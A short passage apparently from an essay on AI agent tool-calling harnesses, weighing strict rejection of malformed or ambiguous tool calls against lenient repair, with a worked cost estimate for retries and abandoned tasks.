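trungutt argues that strict parsing wastes turns. Open models made the same few mistakes across many of Docker's tools, received an error that was hard to read, and usually repeated the mistake. By this account, people then blamed the models for what was really a fault in the harness.

Strictness can also block valid calls. When two equally trusted servers offered a tool with the same name, Iyer's strict registry rejected every call that didn't specify the server. A more lenient version selected one of the two and rejected calls only when the servers had different levels of trust. This removed the unnecessary rejections, though the two tools might not behave identically.

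The 2-cent retry understates the cost of refusing a call, because some refused calls never recover. Suppose 15% never do, which is close to what Xu and Wu measured, and each abandoned task costs the user $1. Re-asking then costs $0.02 + 0.15 × $1 = $0.17, and the largest potential loss at which repair is worthwhile rises from $4 to $34. This threshold would be higher still for a weaker model that recovers less often. That is a good reason to wrap bare strings for a search tool, but a deletion that could cost $20,000 remains far above the threshold.
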